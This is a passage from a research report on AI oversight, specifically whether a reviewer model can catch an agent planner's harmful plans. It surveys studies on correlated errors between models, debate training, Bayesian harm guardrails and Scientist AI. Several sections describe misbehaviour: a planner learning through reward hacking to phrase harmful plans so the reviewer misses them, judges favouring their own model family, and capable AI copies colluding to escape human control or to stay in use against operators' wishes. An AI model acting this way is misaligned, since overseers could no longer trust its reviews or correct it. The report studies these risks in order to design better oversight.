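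Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family (0.44) than between judges from different families (0.39), and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Gemini and Claude had the highest correlation, 0.60. Applying the catch-rate formula to Kohli's figures shows that Gemini was right on only about 26% of the items that Claude got wrong, while GPT-4o-mini was right on about 36% of the items that GPT-4o got wrong. In this test, GPT-4o-mini was therefore a better check on a model from its own company than Gemini was on a rival's model.

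Eckhardt and Lee showed with their model that shared difficulty can produce correlations of this size without any shared component. Kohli tested for this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. If the correlation arose because those items were hard for everyone, it should have survived the shuffling. It fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so what people find hard accounts for little of the overlap. Some items may still be hard for language models in ways that people do not notice. That difficulty probably comes from how developers train the models, so it is doubtful that anyone could separate it from shared training.

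Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel of nine judges was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. This check matters because where people disagree more, the majority view may be wrong, and judges who reject it together may be right.

Changing the instructions did not help either. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options and made the judges' output more random, but the correlation barely changed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Together, the 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and changing the prompt added little compared with changing the model family. These results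 weaken Herd's hope that a critic's instructions will make a second instance notice what the first missed, although none of these prompts asked a judge to look for side effects.

Model family mattered more here than in Kohli's panel, but using different families was not enough by itself to make errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that errors were still not independent when models from different families shared a prompt.

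How much model family matters seems to depend on the task. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, ICML 2026) estimates the "coupling" between judges, which is how strongly two judges tend to agree beyond what the true answer and the other judges' verdicts explain.

| Task | Two Anthropic models | Two Meta models | Two DeepSeek models | Models from different families |
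|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating search results for relevance | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Recognising toxic content | 0.441 | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.296 |
| Rating summaries | 0.316 | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.111 |

Coupling was higher within families than across them in eight of nine cases, though the poster describes it as consistently higher. The exception was two DeepSeek models rating summaries, which were slightly less coupled than models from different families. The differences for search results are small, and the table has no margins of error. The gap is widest for toxic content, where coupling averages 0.50 within families and 0.30 across them. Rating toxic content is also the task most like risk review of the three, because the judges must decide whether something is harmful, and developers train their models specifically on such decisions.

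An operator with several judges can correct for some of the correlation between them. On toxic content, weighted voting that treats judges as independent was 69% accurate, and Balasubramanian and colleagues raised this to 79% by modelling which judges tend to agree. Kohli tried other methods, and the best stable one recovered only about a tenth of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlation. Neither approach helps much when an operator has one planner and one reviewer, because there are no further votes to compare.

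### Coding agents repeat an old experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested AI on a programming task rather than on answering questions. They gave Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor specification to coding agents and made 69 attempts, using combinations of five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of entrance test as the students' programs and were then tested on the million inputs.

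Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of these joint failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points lie nearly in a line. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

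Using a different agent reduced the overlap somewhat. Among the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs by the same agent and 55% of pairs by different agents. The failures had no positive correlation in 12% of same-agent pairs and 32% of different-agent pairs.

Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful, and 68% of the trios never failed. But at least 5% of the trios failed on 419 inputs, because two or more of their programs had the same fault.

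A reviewer's skill could matter more than how much it differs from the AI it reviews. OpenAI's Codex wrote eleven programs that passed the entrance test, and none of them failed on any of the million inputs. Any of them would have been a perfect reviewer for any other in this experiment, whatever the two had in common. The experiment used a single specification that researchers have published and discussed for forty years, so the result may be weak evidence about unfamiliar work.

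### How a common origin leads to approval

Shared training data can affect both the model that produces work and the model that reviews it. Ghanem cites an analysis of 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack and that all nine models made similar errors. A model that has learned an insecure pattern as the normal way to write code will tend to produce that pattern and to overlook it when reviewing.

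Models also tend to favour their own writing. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for it. Later work, which Khullar and colleagues review, found a similar preference for text from related models and traced it partly to familiarity. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, and it tends to give higher ratings to text made up of such words.

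*Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured how much judges favor answers from their own model family, holding constant which family had written the answers. Every family tested got more support from the judge of its own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and differences in quality did not explain this. The probability the judge assigned to the text accounted for 61% of the association, though the study does not claim to show that familiarity causes the preference. The judges compared two answers, so a reviewer assessing a single plan may behave differently. If it were lenient to a similar degree, that would matter most in borderline cases.

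One model can also pick up another's traits from training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The effect largely vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models.

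This could matter to a company that trains its reviewer on the planner's past output. The company might remove every bad plan from that output and still pass on the tendency that produced them, because no content filter would detect it. Choosing a different base model would probably prevent this, which is one of the clearer reasons to choose one. However, nobody seems to have measured the effect between a planner and its reviewer, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a habit of overlooking yearly jobs.

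A planner and a reviewer with different base models can still behave alike if their developers use the same methods to make them safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's outputs and training steers the model towards what they rate highly. This works only if the raters recognise good behaviour. If raters at two companies consistently overlook the same kind of harm, the planner and the reviewer may both learn to treat it as acceptable, even if the companies share no data.

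In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined this problem for safety methods in general. They checked seven methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions would affect several methods at once. They therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails under different conditions from the others.

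The analysis is theoretical and compares methods, not pairs of models. Applying it to a planner and its reviewer is a modest further step, since a reviewer that learned what counts as harm in the same way as the planner can hardly judge harm independently.

### From exam questions to dangerous plans

Most of these experiments used exam questions or the grading of short texts, and almost none had a model review a proposed action for risk. Ghanem believes that AI systems that build, defend and test software will fail together, but calls this a hypothesis that nobody has measured directly.

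Real reviews might go better, for two reasons. First, the judges in these studies mostly just read a short text and judged it, while a reviewer with access to the company's systems can look things up. One search for programs that use the warranty records would answer the retailer's question, whichever model ran it. Second, a planner and a reviewer have different tasks, while an exam gives every model the same one.

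Other differences suggest the opposite. Exam questions have agreed answers, and developers can train models to give them, but whether a plan is too dangerous is often a matter of judgement. The models learned that judgement from similar safety examples, and the results on toxic content suggest that related models are especially alike in such judgements. A capable planner also drops obviously harmful ideas itself, so its reviewer mainly sees dangers that are hard for models of that kind to detect.

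The correlations may not hold for reviewers that look for dangers. Their size depends on the mix of easy and hard cases and on how often each model errs, so we can learn little about reviewers that miss one danger in a hundred from judges that are wrong on a third of the items. Developers have also replaced the models tested, even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Ron and colleagues used and which were among the newest. If errors keep converging as models improve, the older figures overstate the benefit of using a reviewer from a different developer.

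The direction of the effect does seem safe to carry over to risk review. Studies with quite different tasks and methods all found that models' errors overlap far more than chance would produce, and that the overlap persists between models from different companies. It would be odd if risk review were an exception, and an operator who claims it is should have to provide evidence.

### What a change of developer buys

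The table gives rough estimates based on three of the measurements, on the assumption that the planner and reviewer each miss 10% of harmful proposals and that their misses are as correlated as the judges' errors in each study. The first two rows use Kohli's panel, and the third uses the online-shop labels from SynthAVE.

| Task on which the correlation comes from | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Catch rate, same family | Catch rate, different families |
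|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 | 51% | 55% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 0.54 | 0.43 | 41% | 51% |
| Labels for online shops | 0.53 | 0.34 | 42% | 59% |

On these figures, a reviewer from another developer would catch between 4 and 17 more of every 100 dangers that the planner missed. That may well be worth the money where a mistake would be serious. The reviewer would still miss more than 40 of the 100, while an independent reviewer would miss 10.

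The gain is probably larger for an operator whose present reviewer shares the planner's base model. "Same family" in these studies covers models as different as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the two Llama models that agreed on 97% of their joint errors suggest that closely related models are much more alike than average. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, without measuring it, that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a common cause. With miss rates of 10%, such a reviewer would catch only about 10% of the planner's misses. The panels above suggest a lower figure than 90%, but no experiment here tested two products of one base model on dangerous plans, so 90% could be right for such pairs.

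Switching to a reviewer from another developer leaves in place much of what causes the planner and reviewer to fail together. The new model has probably been trained on most of the same internet text and learned about harm by similar methods, and it receives the same task description with the same omissions. It may also be worse at the job. The results for Codex, Claude and Gemini suggest choosing a reviewer by how well it has caught the planner's actual mistakes, and using the developer's name only as a first guess.

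An operator that can't afford to use a second developer's model should at least have a fresh instance review the plan. This costs little and removes a bias that Khullar and colleagues found in every model they tested, though not on every task. The case for using a second developer's model is stronger when the planner is more capable, because Lu and colleagues found that better models gained less from checking their own work and were more useful for checking other models' work.

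## Incentives: whether the reviewer has reason to side with the planner

A reviewer from another developer is of little use if its training has taught it to approve plans. Its verdicts depend on both the dangers it can detect and the behavior that training rewarded. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever habits earn a high score, and this section calls those habits the model's incentives. This definition doesn't assume that the model wants a high score or knows that it is being scored.

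### Rewards for finished work

Suppose the retailer's planner and reviewer each gain one point for a completed task and lose 20 if someone discovers during training that the result did harm. The reviewer estimates a 10% chance that a deletion will do harm. If training catches every harm, approval averages 1 − 20 × 0.10, or −1 point, and the reviewer learns to block the deletion. If training catches only a quarter of harms, approval averages +0.5 points, and the reviewer learns to approve the deletion even though its risk estimate is still 10%. Training would score the November task before anyone discovered the lost warranties in December, so the reviewer would lose no points for them, however likely they were.

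The планner and the reviewer weigh the same gains and losses, so any risk worth taking for the planner is also worth taking for the reviewer. The reviewer can correct a wrong estimate of the risk, but it has no reason to be more cautious than the planner about taking it.

Few operators would choose this reward for a reviewer, but they can end up with something close to it. A general-purpose model that has learned to get tasks done still tends to do so when a written instruction makes it a reviewer. Operators also add pressure. In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, Herd expects developers to avoid a review process that uses too many resources or vetoes too many plans. He calls this a substantial caveat to his proposal and thinks any realistic approach would face it.

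### Rewards for accurate estimates

A developer can instead reward the reviewer for estimating risk accurately, whether or not the plan goes ahead. One way is to penalise the squared gap between the estimate and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. If the true probability of harm is p and the reviewer reports x, its average penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the average penalty is lowest when x = p. For a deletion with a 10% risk, the average penalty is 0.09 for a report of 10%, 0.10 for a report of zero and 0.25 for a report of 50%. The reviewer therefore gains nothing by changing its report to support or oppose the planner.

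The outcome of a plan is hard to determine. If a plan is blocked, no one finds out whether it would have done harm, and the harm from an approved plan may take months to appear. Developers can ask people to label plans instead, but the reviewer then learns to predict their labels and to overlook the same dangers they do. Agreement with labels may not carry over to new cases either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories its developers had used to tune it. With the same instructions, it matched them only 52% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

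When harms are rare, a reviewer can keep its penalty low without ever warning anyone about a particular plan. If one plan in 100 is harmful, a reviewer that reports a 1% risk for every plan is right about the overall rate and has an average penalty of only 0.0099.

Even a reviewer that learns from true outcomes may have trouble getting others to act on what it has learned. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used correct answers to train a critic of mathematical solutions. The critic could learn to convince an AI judge, but slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were erratic and hard to change.

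### Opposed rewards

Giving the planner and the reviewer opposed rewards removes their shared interest in approving plans. In the simplest version, the reviewer gains a point whenever it blocks a plan, so it learns to block everything. Rewarding only correct blocks brings back the problem of determining which blocks are correct. Designers therefore add a judge, whose verdict divides a fixed reward between the planner and the reviewer.

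In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a generator solves a mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model, the judge, votes eight times on whether it is right. If six votes favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. This gives the critic reason to look for every flaw, but also to persuade the judge that a correct solution is wrong. In early runs, the critic's arguments grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting the critic to 150 words prevented this, but also kept it from explaining complicated errors in full.

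At the retailer, a reviewer with this reward would mention yearly jobs if it could think of them. It would also object to harmless deletions, so a judge would have to decide which objections were valid. Opposed rewards make the quality of the review depend on that judge, which may be a model with the same gaps as the planner and the reviewer.

### When the verdict trains the planner

Using the reviewer's verdict as the planner's training reward looks efficient because the planner learns from every objection. Suppose the retailer's planner produces 900 safe plans and 100 harmful ones in every 1,000. The reviewer approves all the safe plans, stops 90 of the harmful ones and mistakenly approves the other 10. The developer then trains the planner by giving it a point for each approval.

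The planner gradually stops producing the kinds of plans that the reviewer blocks. If the reviewer objects to deleting records described as customer records but accepts the deletion of "unused records", the planner eventually writes only about "unused records". The planner gets no information about whether a program will need those records in December. For every 900 safe plans, it still produces the 10 harmful ones that the reviewer missed.

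The harmful share of the planner's output has fallen from 10% to 1.1%, but the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 90% to zero. The reviewer has not changed and would still catch 90% of the harmful plans in the planner's original output. The two systems were independent when training began, but training has left the planner making only the errors that this reviewer misses, without either system intending it.

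The problem gets worse if the planner is also rewarded for saving money. Deleting records saves more than moving them to cheaper storage, so harmful plans that pass review may earn more reward than safe ones. If each round of training doubles the ratio of these harmful plans to safe ones, they outnumber the safe plans after seven rounds.

Researchers call this reward hacking: training raises the measured score while the quality it is supposed to measure stagnates or falls. Kenton and colleagues observed it in their comparison runs, which had no critic. They trained a model about the size of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself, slightly more than the model in training could at the start, but that model soon overtook it. As training went on, the judge's approval rose and the share of correct solutions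 fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, calculated the same way as ρ, declined steadily.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for tasks without answer keys. Models trained on a small judge's verdicts eventually earned very high scores from it, while a much larger judge not used in the training rated them lower and lower. When the training judge reasoned before giving a verdict, the larger judge's ratings also fell, but later.

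A model can learn quite superficial habits from a judge. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes training in which a lie detector helped determine the reward. The smallest model came to open nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately". Many of those answers were truthful, but the opening seems to have earned a high reward whatever followed it. The Llama models in the same study picked up only mild habits of this sort.

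Adding judges removes only some of the errors. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), only a judge's consistent errors pass to the model it trains, because networks learn patterns more readily than random noise. If all the judges in a panel had the same doubt about a kind of answer, the model they trained learned to refuse to give it. That finding is about too much caution, whereas the retailer has to worry about too little. However, the paper also cites two studies in which models learned to exploit a judge's wrongful approvals.

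### Using the verdict only to block

A reader of Herd's post asked whether the review would supply a danger score for training the planner. Herd answered that the review would only determine whether a plan goes ahead, and that the agents he has in mind don't train while they work. In the post, he argues that without further reinforcement learning, nothing directly pushes the network to deceive its reviewer. He contrasts this with Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model criticises its own response against written principles and then trains on the improved version.

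If the retailer only blocks plans, 900 safe plans and 10 harmful ones get through, which is the same mixture the planner produces after training on the verdicts. The training therefore avoids 90 blocked plans but doesn't make the approved plans any safer, and it exposes the retailer to the growth in harmful plans described above.

The reader doubted that developers would stop there, because further reinforcement learning would make the agent more capable. As a compromise, the reader suggested that the developer finish training the planner, freeze its network and only then switch on the reviewer, so that no verdict could alter the network.

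Verdicts can still shape the plans even if the network is frozen. Herd expects agents to learn by writing notes about their experiences, and notes on which plans passed could have some of the same effect as training. If a blocked planner can revise and resubmit, each attempt is another chance for the reviewer to err. A reviewer that misses 10% of harmful plans, independently on each attempt, has a better than even chance of approving one within seven attempts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a case in which repeated revision against a judge raised the score through meaningless changes of wording, without breaking any rule. If a developer trains the next planner on the approved plans, the accumulated verdicts will shape that planner too.

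An operator that wants its reviewer to stay independent should therefore limit resubmissions and keep verdicts out of the planner's notes and training data. But the planner will then keep proposing harmful plans it might otherwise have learned to avoid.

### Debate between two copies

The best-known proposal for opposed rewards is *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which suggests training an AI to argue against a copy of itself before a human judge. Both copies see a question or a proposed action and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which copy said the most true and useful things, and that copy is rewarded at the other's expense.

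If one copy proposes the retailer's deletion, the other can point out that the log covers only eleven months and may miss programs that run once a year. The proposer must then rebut that point or lose. After many such debates, a model should learn not to propose a deletion that its opponent could easily defeat. The debates are mainly a training method, so once the model is in use, it can give its answer without a debate.

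The judge can be much weaker than the debaters because it only has to settle the point on which they disagree. Suppose one copy claims to know the result of a calculation with a million steps. It states the result at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains an error. The first copy then does the same for that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds, they disagree over a single step, which the judge can check.

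Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can do only quick calculations and checks an answer without an opponent's help can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With perfect play, a debate before the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably much larger and includes working out who wins many board games. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that limit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later described formal debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited.

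The debate proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. Training must also find strategies that neither copy can gain by changing alone, and the judge must be able to give up a false belief when the argument goes against it. Any evidence the debaters reveal must be genuine, because a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

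Opposed rewards can make a copy look for a danger it would otherwise ignore, but they can't supply knowledge that neither copy has. Suppose the planner misses 100 dangers, and the model would recognise 60 of them if something made it look, but not the other 40. A copy rewarded for opposing the planner might raise all 60. It would raise none of the other 40, so the judge would never be asked to examine a premise that both copies accept. An unrelated model, or one with the job calendar, might recognise some of those 40. The value of a debating copy depends on how real misses divide between these two kinds, which nobody seems to have measured.

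Irving and colleagues discuss a similar limit. A judge can reward a debater for admitting ignorance if the debater can show that the question is too hard to settle. They note that people would notice if debaters did this too often, but might not notice when a debater should admit ignorance and its opponent cannot show that it should.

### What debates have achieved so far

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them and the dishonest player had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that commitment, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%. Both players saw the whole picture, so the experiment could not test what happens when they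 overlook the same thing.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the later experiments. Debates helped judges when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. Without such an advantage, judges did not consistently do better than when they answered alone, and one study found a benefit only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results suggest that a debate between two copies of a model helps a judge that knows less than they do, but has little benefit when the judge is a third copy.

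In one set of experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known technologies, one assigned the true claim and the other the false one. Human judges chose correctly 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a clear improvement, though a coin toss would score 50%. Listening to one adviser who argued for an assigned answer did not help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that such comparisons can make debate look better than it is, because an adviser who must defend an answer it would not have chosen is an artificially weak alternative.

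AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the debates. When all the judges were the same model, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority corrected theirs. In panels of different models, the reverse happened. This suggests that variety among the judges matters more than one might hope when relying on a debate between copies.

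Human judges can be persuaded for the wrong reasons too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 62% of judges sided with the debater whose argument exploited a common bias. Most of the judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies did not, but there were only eight of them.

The strongest evidence for opposed rewards comes from training. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to the runs described above, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.6% without the critic to 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but one more round of debate made up for that.

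The generator and the critic in this experiment were the same network with different instructions, so opposed rewards can make a model useful as its own opponent. But a capable model can find mathematical errors by checking its work again, whereas the retailer's problem lies in a fact missing from the log. The experiment had no critic with different training, so it cannot show how many errors the generator and the critic both missed. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The model in that study could already solve most of the problems before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting how long it could reason.

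### Whether planner and reviewer would cooperate

So far this section has assumed that the planner and the reviewer have tendencies but no aims beyond their tasks. Some researchers worry that more capable systems with goals of their own might deliberately help each other escape human control. If such collusion were inevitable, a reviewer would be useless for checking the planners that most need review. Eric Drexler, who proposed dividing work among many AI systems, argues that collusion is not inevitable.

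Drexler thinks cooperation of this kind is fragile when the systems differ in history, knowledge and task, and when any one of them can expose the rest. He adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems that way, because varied planners produce better proposals, varied critics find more faults, and a fixed model that handles each problem separately gives more stable results. The table compares his conditions with those of a planner and a reviewer made from one model.

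| What makes cooperation difficult, according to Drexler | A planner and reviewer made from one model |
|---|---|
| Many participants | There are only two |
| A single defector can spoil it | True if the reviewer's objection blocks the plan, but there is only one possible defector |
| Different histories and opposed objectives | The histories are the same, and the objectives differ only if training made them differ |
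| Restricted communication | The operator can arrange this, though the plan itself is a message |
| Single decisions, with little view of what others do | True of a fresh instance, unless the planner learns from past verdicts |
| No shared knowledge of the situation | Both learned the same things in training |

A planner and reviewer that are copies of each other fail the conditions on numbers, history and shared knowledge, and an operator cannot fix any of these failures by changing the instructions. Drexler does not rely on copies. He accepts that they will give the same deceptive answer to the same question and that a designer must sometimes count them as a single source of information. He thinks some precautions would still work on them, such as limiting what they can send each other and rerunning one from a saved state under different conditions to see how it behaves.

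Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, replied that twenty systems much smarter than people would probably find a way to cooperate if they would all gain by it. They could predict one another's reasoning well enough to trust each other, while people could not predict theirs. He thinks only systems with exactly opposite goals would have a firm reason not to cooperate, and that nobody knows how to train goals that precisely.

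This objection also applies to opposed rewards. When two copies are trained by debate, their scores add up to one, so neither can score higher unless the other scores lower. But if the copies have goals beyond the debate, they may both prefer some outcomes, such as staying in use when the operator would rather switch both off. Other participants in the discussion answered that systems with different goals have no more reason to side with each other than with people, and that some systems might side with people.

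Drexler also argues that, because his opponents claim capable systems would always cooperate against people, he needs only to show that some arrangements would prevent it, and one arrangement that fails does not refute him. One critic responded that developers must choose between real designs, so they need to know how likely cooperation is in each. Another said that Drexler had not ruled cooperation out and that each design would need detailed analysis. Both points seem right, so an operator still has to show that cooperation is unlikely in its own design, and Drexler's general argument is not enough to show that.

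Nate Soares raised a different objection to dividing AI into separate services. He argued that either the parts are too limited to matter, or one of them is capable enough to pose the whole alignment problem, which is the problem of making a powerful AI pursue what people intend. Drexler replied that his argument does not require limited parts, because it concerns whether capable systems would cooperate. That answers the charge that he assumes weak systems, but a planner that is dangerous by itself remains dangerous if an honest reviewer fails to understand its plan.

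Different systems can cooperate only if they have a way to reach an understanding and a reason to keep to it, and Drexler's conditions work by removing one or the other. The most serious reply, for a planner and reviewer made from one model, is that copies with the same goals don't need an agreement. If the planner favours a plan because of a goal that training gave the model, a copy with the same goal has its own reason to approve it. Neither copy has to send a message, recognise the other or expect anything in return. Restricting communication between them would therefore not prevent the approval, and starting a fresh conversation would not change the goal. Opposed rewards would help only if they changed what the copies pursue as well as how they argue.

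## Reviewers built on a different principle: predictors without goals and fixed rules

A reviewer that pursued no goals would have no reason of its own to approve the planner's plans. Some researchers therefore want the reviewer to be a different kind of system, not a second agent with different instructions. The most developed proposal is Scientist AI, a guardrail without goals proposed by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. A simpler alternative is a fixed program that checks each plan against written rules without machine learning.

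### A system that only predicts

Scientist AI is built around a neural network called the Predictor, which receives a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes flattery and unintended goals in today's models to training that teaches them to imitate human writing and to please people. The Predictor's training is meant to avoid both.

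To avoid imitation, LawZero plans to sort the training data before the Predictor learns from it. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven mathematics count as facts. Everything else is recorded as a claim, with its speaker, place and date. A manual's statement that unread records are safe to delete would be one such claim, and the Predictor would have to judge from other evidence whether it is true. The retailer could treat the planner's reassuring note about the November deletion in the same way, which should make the note less persuasive.

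*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires "consequence-invariant" training to keep the Predictor from learning to please. No training signal may depend on what happens after someone uses a prediction. This is stricter than rewarding accurate estimates, because a system scored on events it can influence can score better by making its own predictions come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its developer may not choose between versions by how well they performed in use. A retailer that tried several versions and kept the one that staff complained about least would break this requirement.

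Ordinary software around the Predictor decides whether to release an answer or allow an action. It first has the Predictor estimate the probability of a listed harm if it does so and if it does not. It refuses if going ahead would raise the probability by more than a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the software withholds the answer.

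### The average estimate and the cautious one

A guardrail of this kind has to estimate harm when several explanations fit the evidence. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, studied how it could avoid estimates that are too low. They start with a list of hypotheses about how the world works. Each hypothesis τ has a prior probability P(τ), and each assigns a probability to the observed data D. Bayes' rule then gives the hypothesis a posterior weight:

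P(τ | D) = P(τ) P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) P(D | τ′), where the sum runs over all the hypotheses.

Each hypothesis also implies some probability that the proposed action will do harm. The usual estimate is the average of these probabilities, weighted by the posterior. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a vote in a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If that member is in the minority, the vote can approve a harmful action. Using the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm would prevent this, but real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so the method has to account for their weights.

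Suppose the retailer's reviewer considers three hypotheses about the 40,000 records. Before reading the access log, it assigns a 72% probability to nobody using them, 25% to staff looking them up now and then, and 3% to a program reading them every December. Eleven months without any access would have a 20% probability if staff used the records, and would be certain under the other two hypotheses. Multiplying each hypothesis's initial probability by the probability of an empty log gives weights of 0.72, 0.05 and 0.03. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.80, gives the posterior probabilities in the third column of the table.

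| Hypothesis | Prior | Weight after the log | Chance that deletion does harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the records | 72% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Staff look them up now and then | 25% | 6.25% | 4% | 0.25% |
| A program reads them every December | 3% | 3.75% | 80% | 3.00% |

The average estimate is the sum of the last column, 3.34%. If the retailer blocks actions with more than a 5% risk of harm, the deletion goes ahead. The cautious method uses the harm estimate of the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm. Here that is the December program, which estimates an 80% risk, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

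### What the theorems guarantee

Bengio and colleagues prove that this cautious estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm, if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and the true hypothesis is on the list. As data accumulate, the true hypothesis gets more weight than any other. Let w\* be its weight and h\* its harm probability, and let w and h be the weight and harm probability of the hypothesis that the cautious method selects. The method selects the hypothesis for which the product of these two numbers is largest, so wh ≥ w\*h\*. Since w is no larger than w\*, h must be at least as large as h\*.

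The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, which depends on how differently the hypotheses predict the data. Two of the retailer's hypotheses predict the same log until December. In the example, the reviewer blocks the deletion only because it gave the December program a 3% prior. With a prior of 0.2%, the largest product would belong to the hypothesis about staff, whose harm estimate is 4%, and the deletion would go ahead.

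A yearly program also breaks the assumption of independent draws, as does an agent whose past actions determine what it sees next. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues prove the weaker result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. They explain this by analogy with a share price. If nobody can expect to profit from holding a share, the chance that its price ever rises to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The inverse of the true hypothesis's weight behaves like such a price, so the weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior.

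The true probability of harm is therefore at most the largest product in the table's last column divided by (δ × the prior of the true hypothesis). For the retailer, with δ at 5% and a true hypothesis whose prior was 3%, this bound is 0.03/0.0015, or 20, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

Bengio and colleagues get a more useful result by using a shortlist of hypotheses. They rank the hypotheses from heaviest to lightest and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier ones. The guardrail then uses the highest harm estimate on the shortlist. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortlist always includes the true hypothesis, so the estimate isn't too low.

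Whether the guardrail blocks the deletion depends on α. At 5%, the shortlist leaves out the December program, the highest remaining estimate is 4%, and the deletion goes ahead. At 3%, the shortlist includes all three hypotheses and the guardrail blocks the deletion. But to be 95% sure of keeping a true hypothesis with a 3% prior, the retailer would need α below 0.15%. A hypothesis with little more than a thousandth of the total weight could then block a plan, and for most deletions someone could think of a far-fetched story with that much weight. The retailer also has to choose α without knowing which hypothesis is true or what prior it had.

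### The exploding bandit

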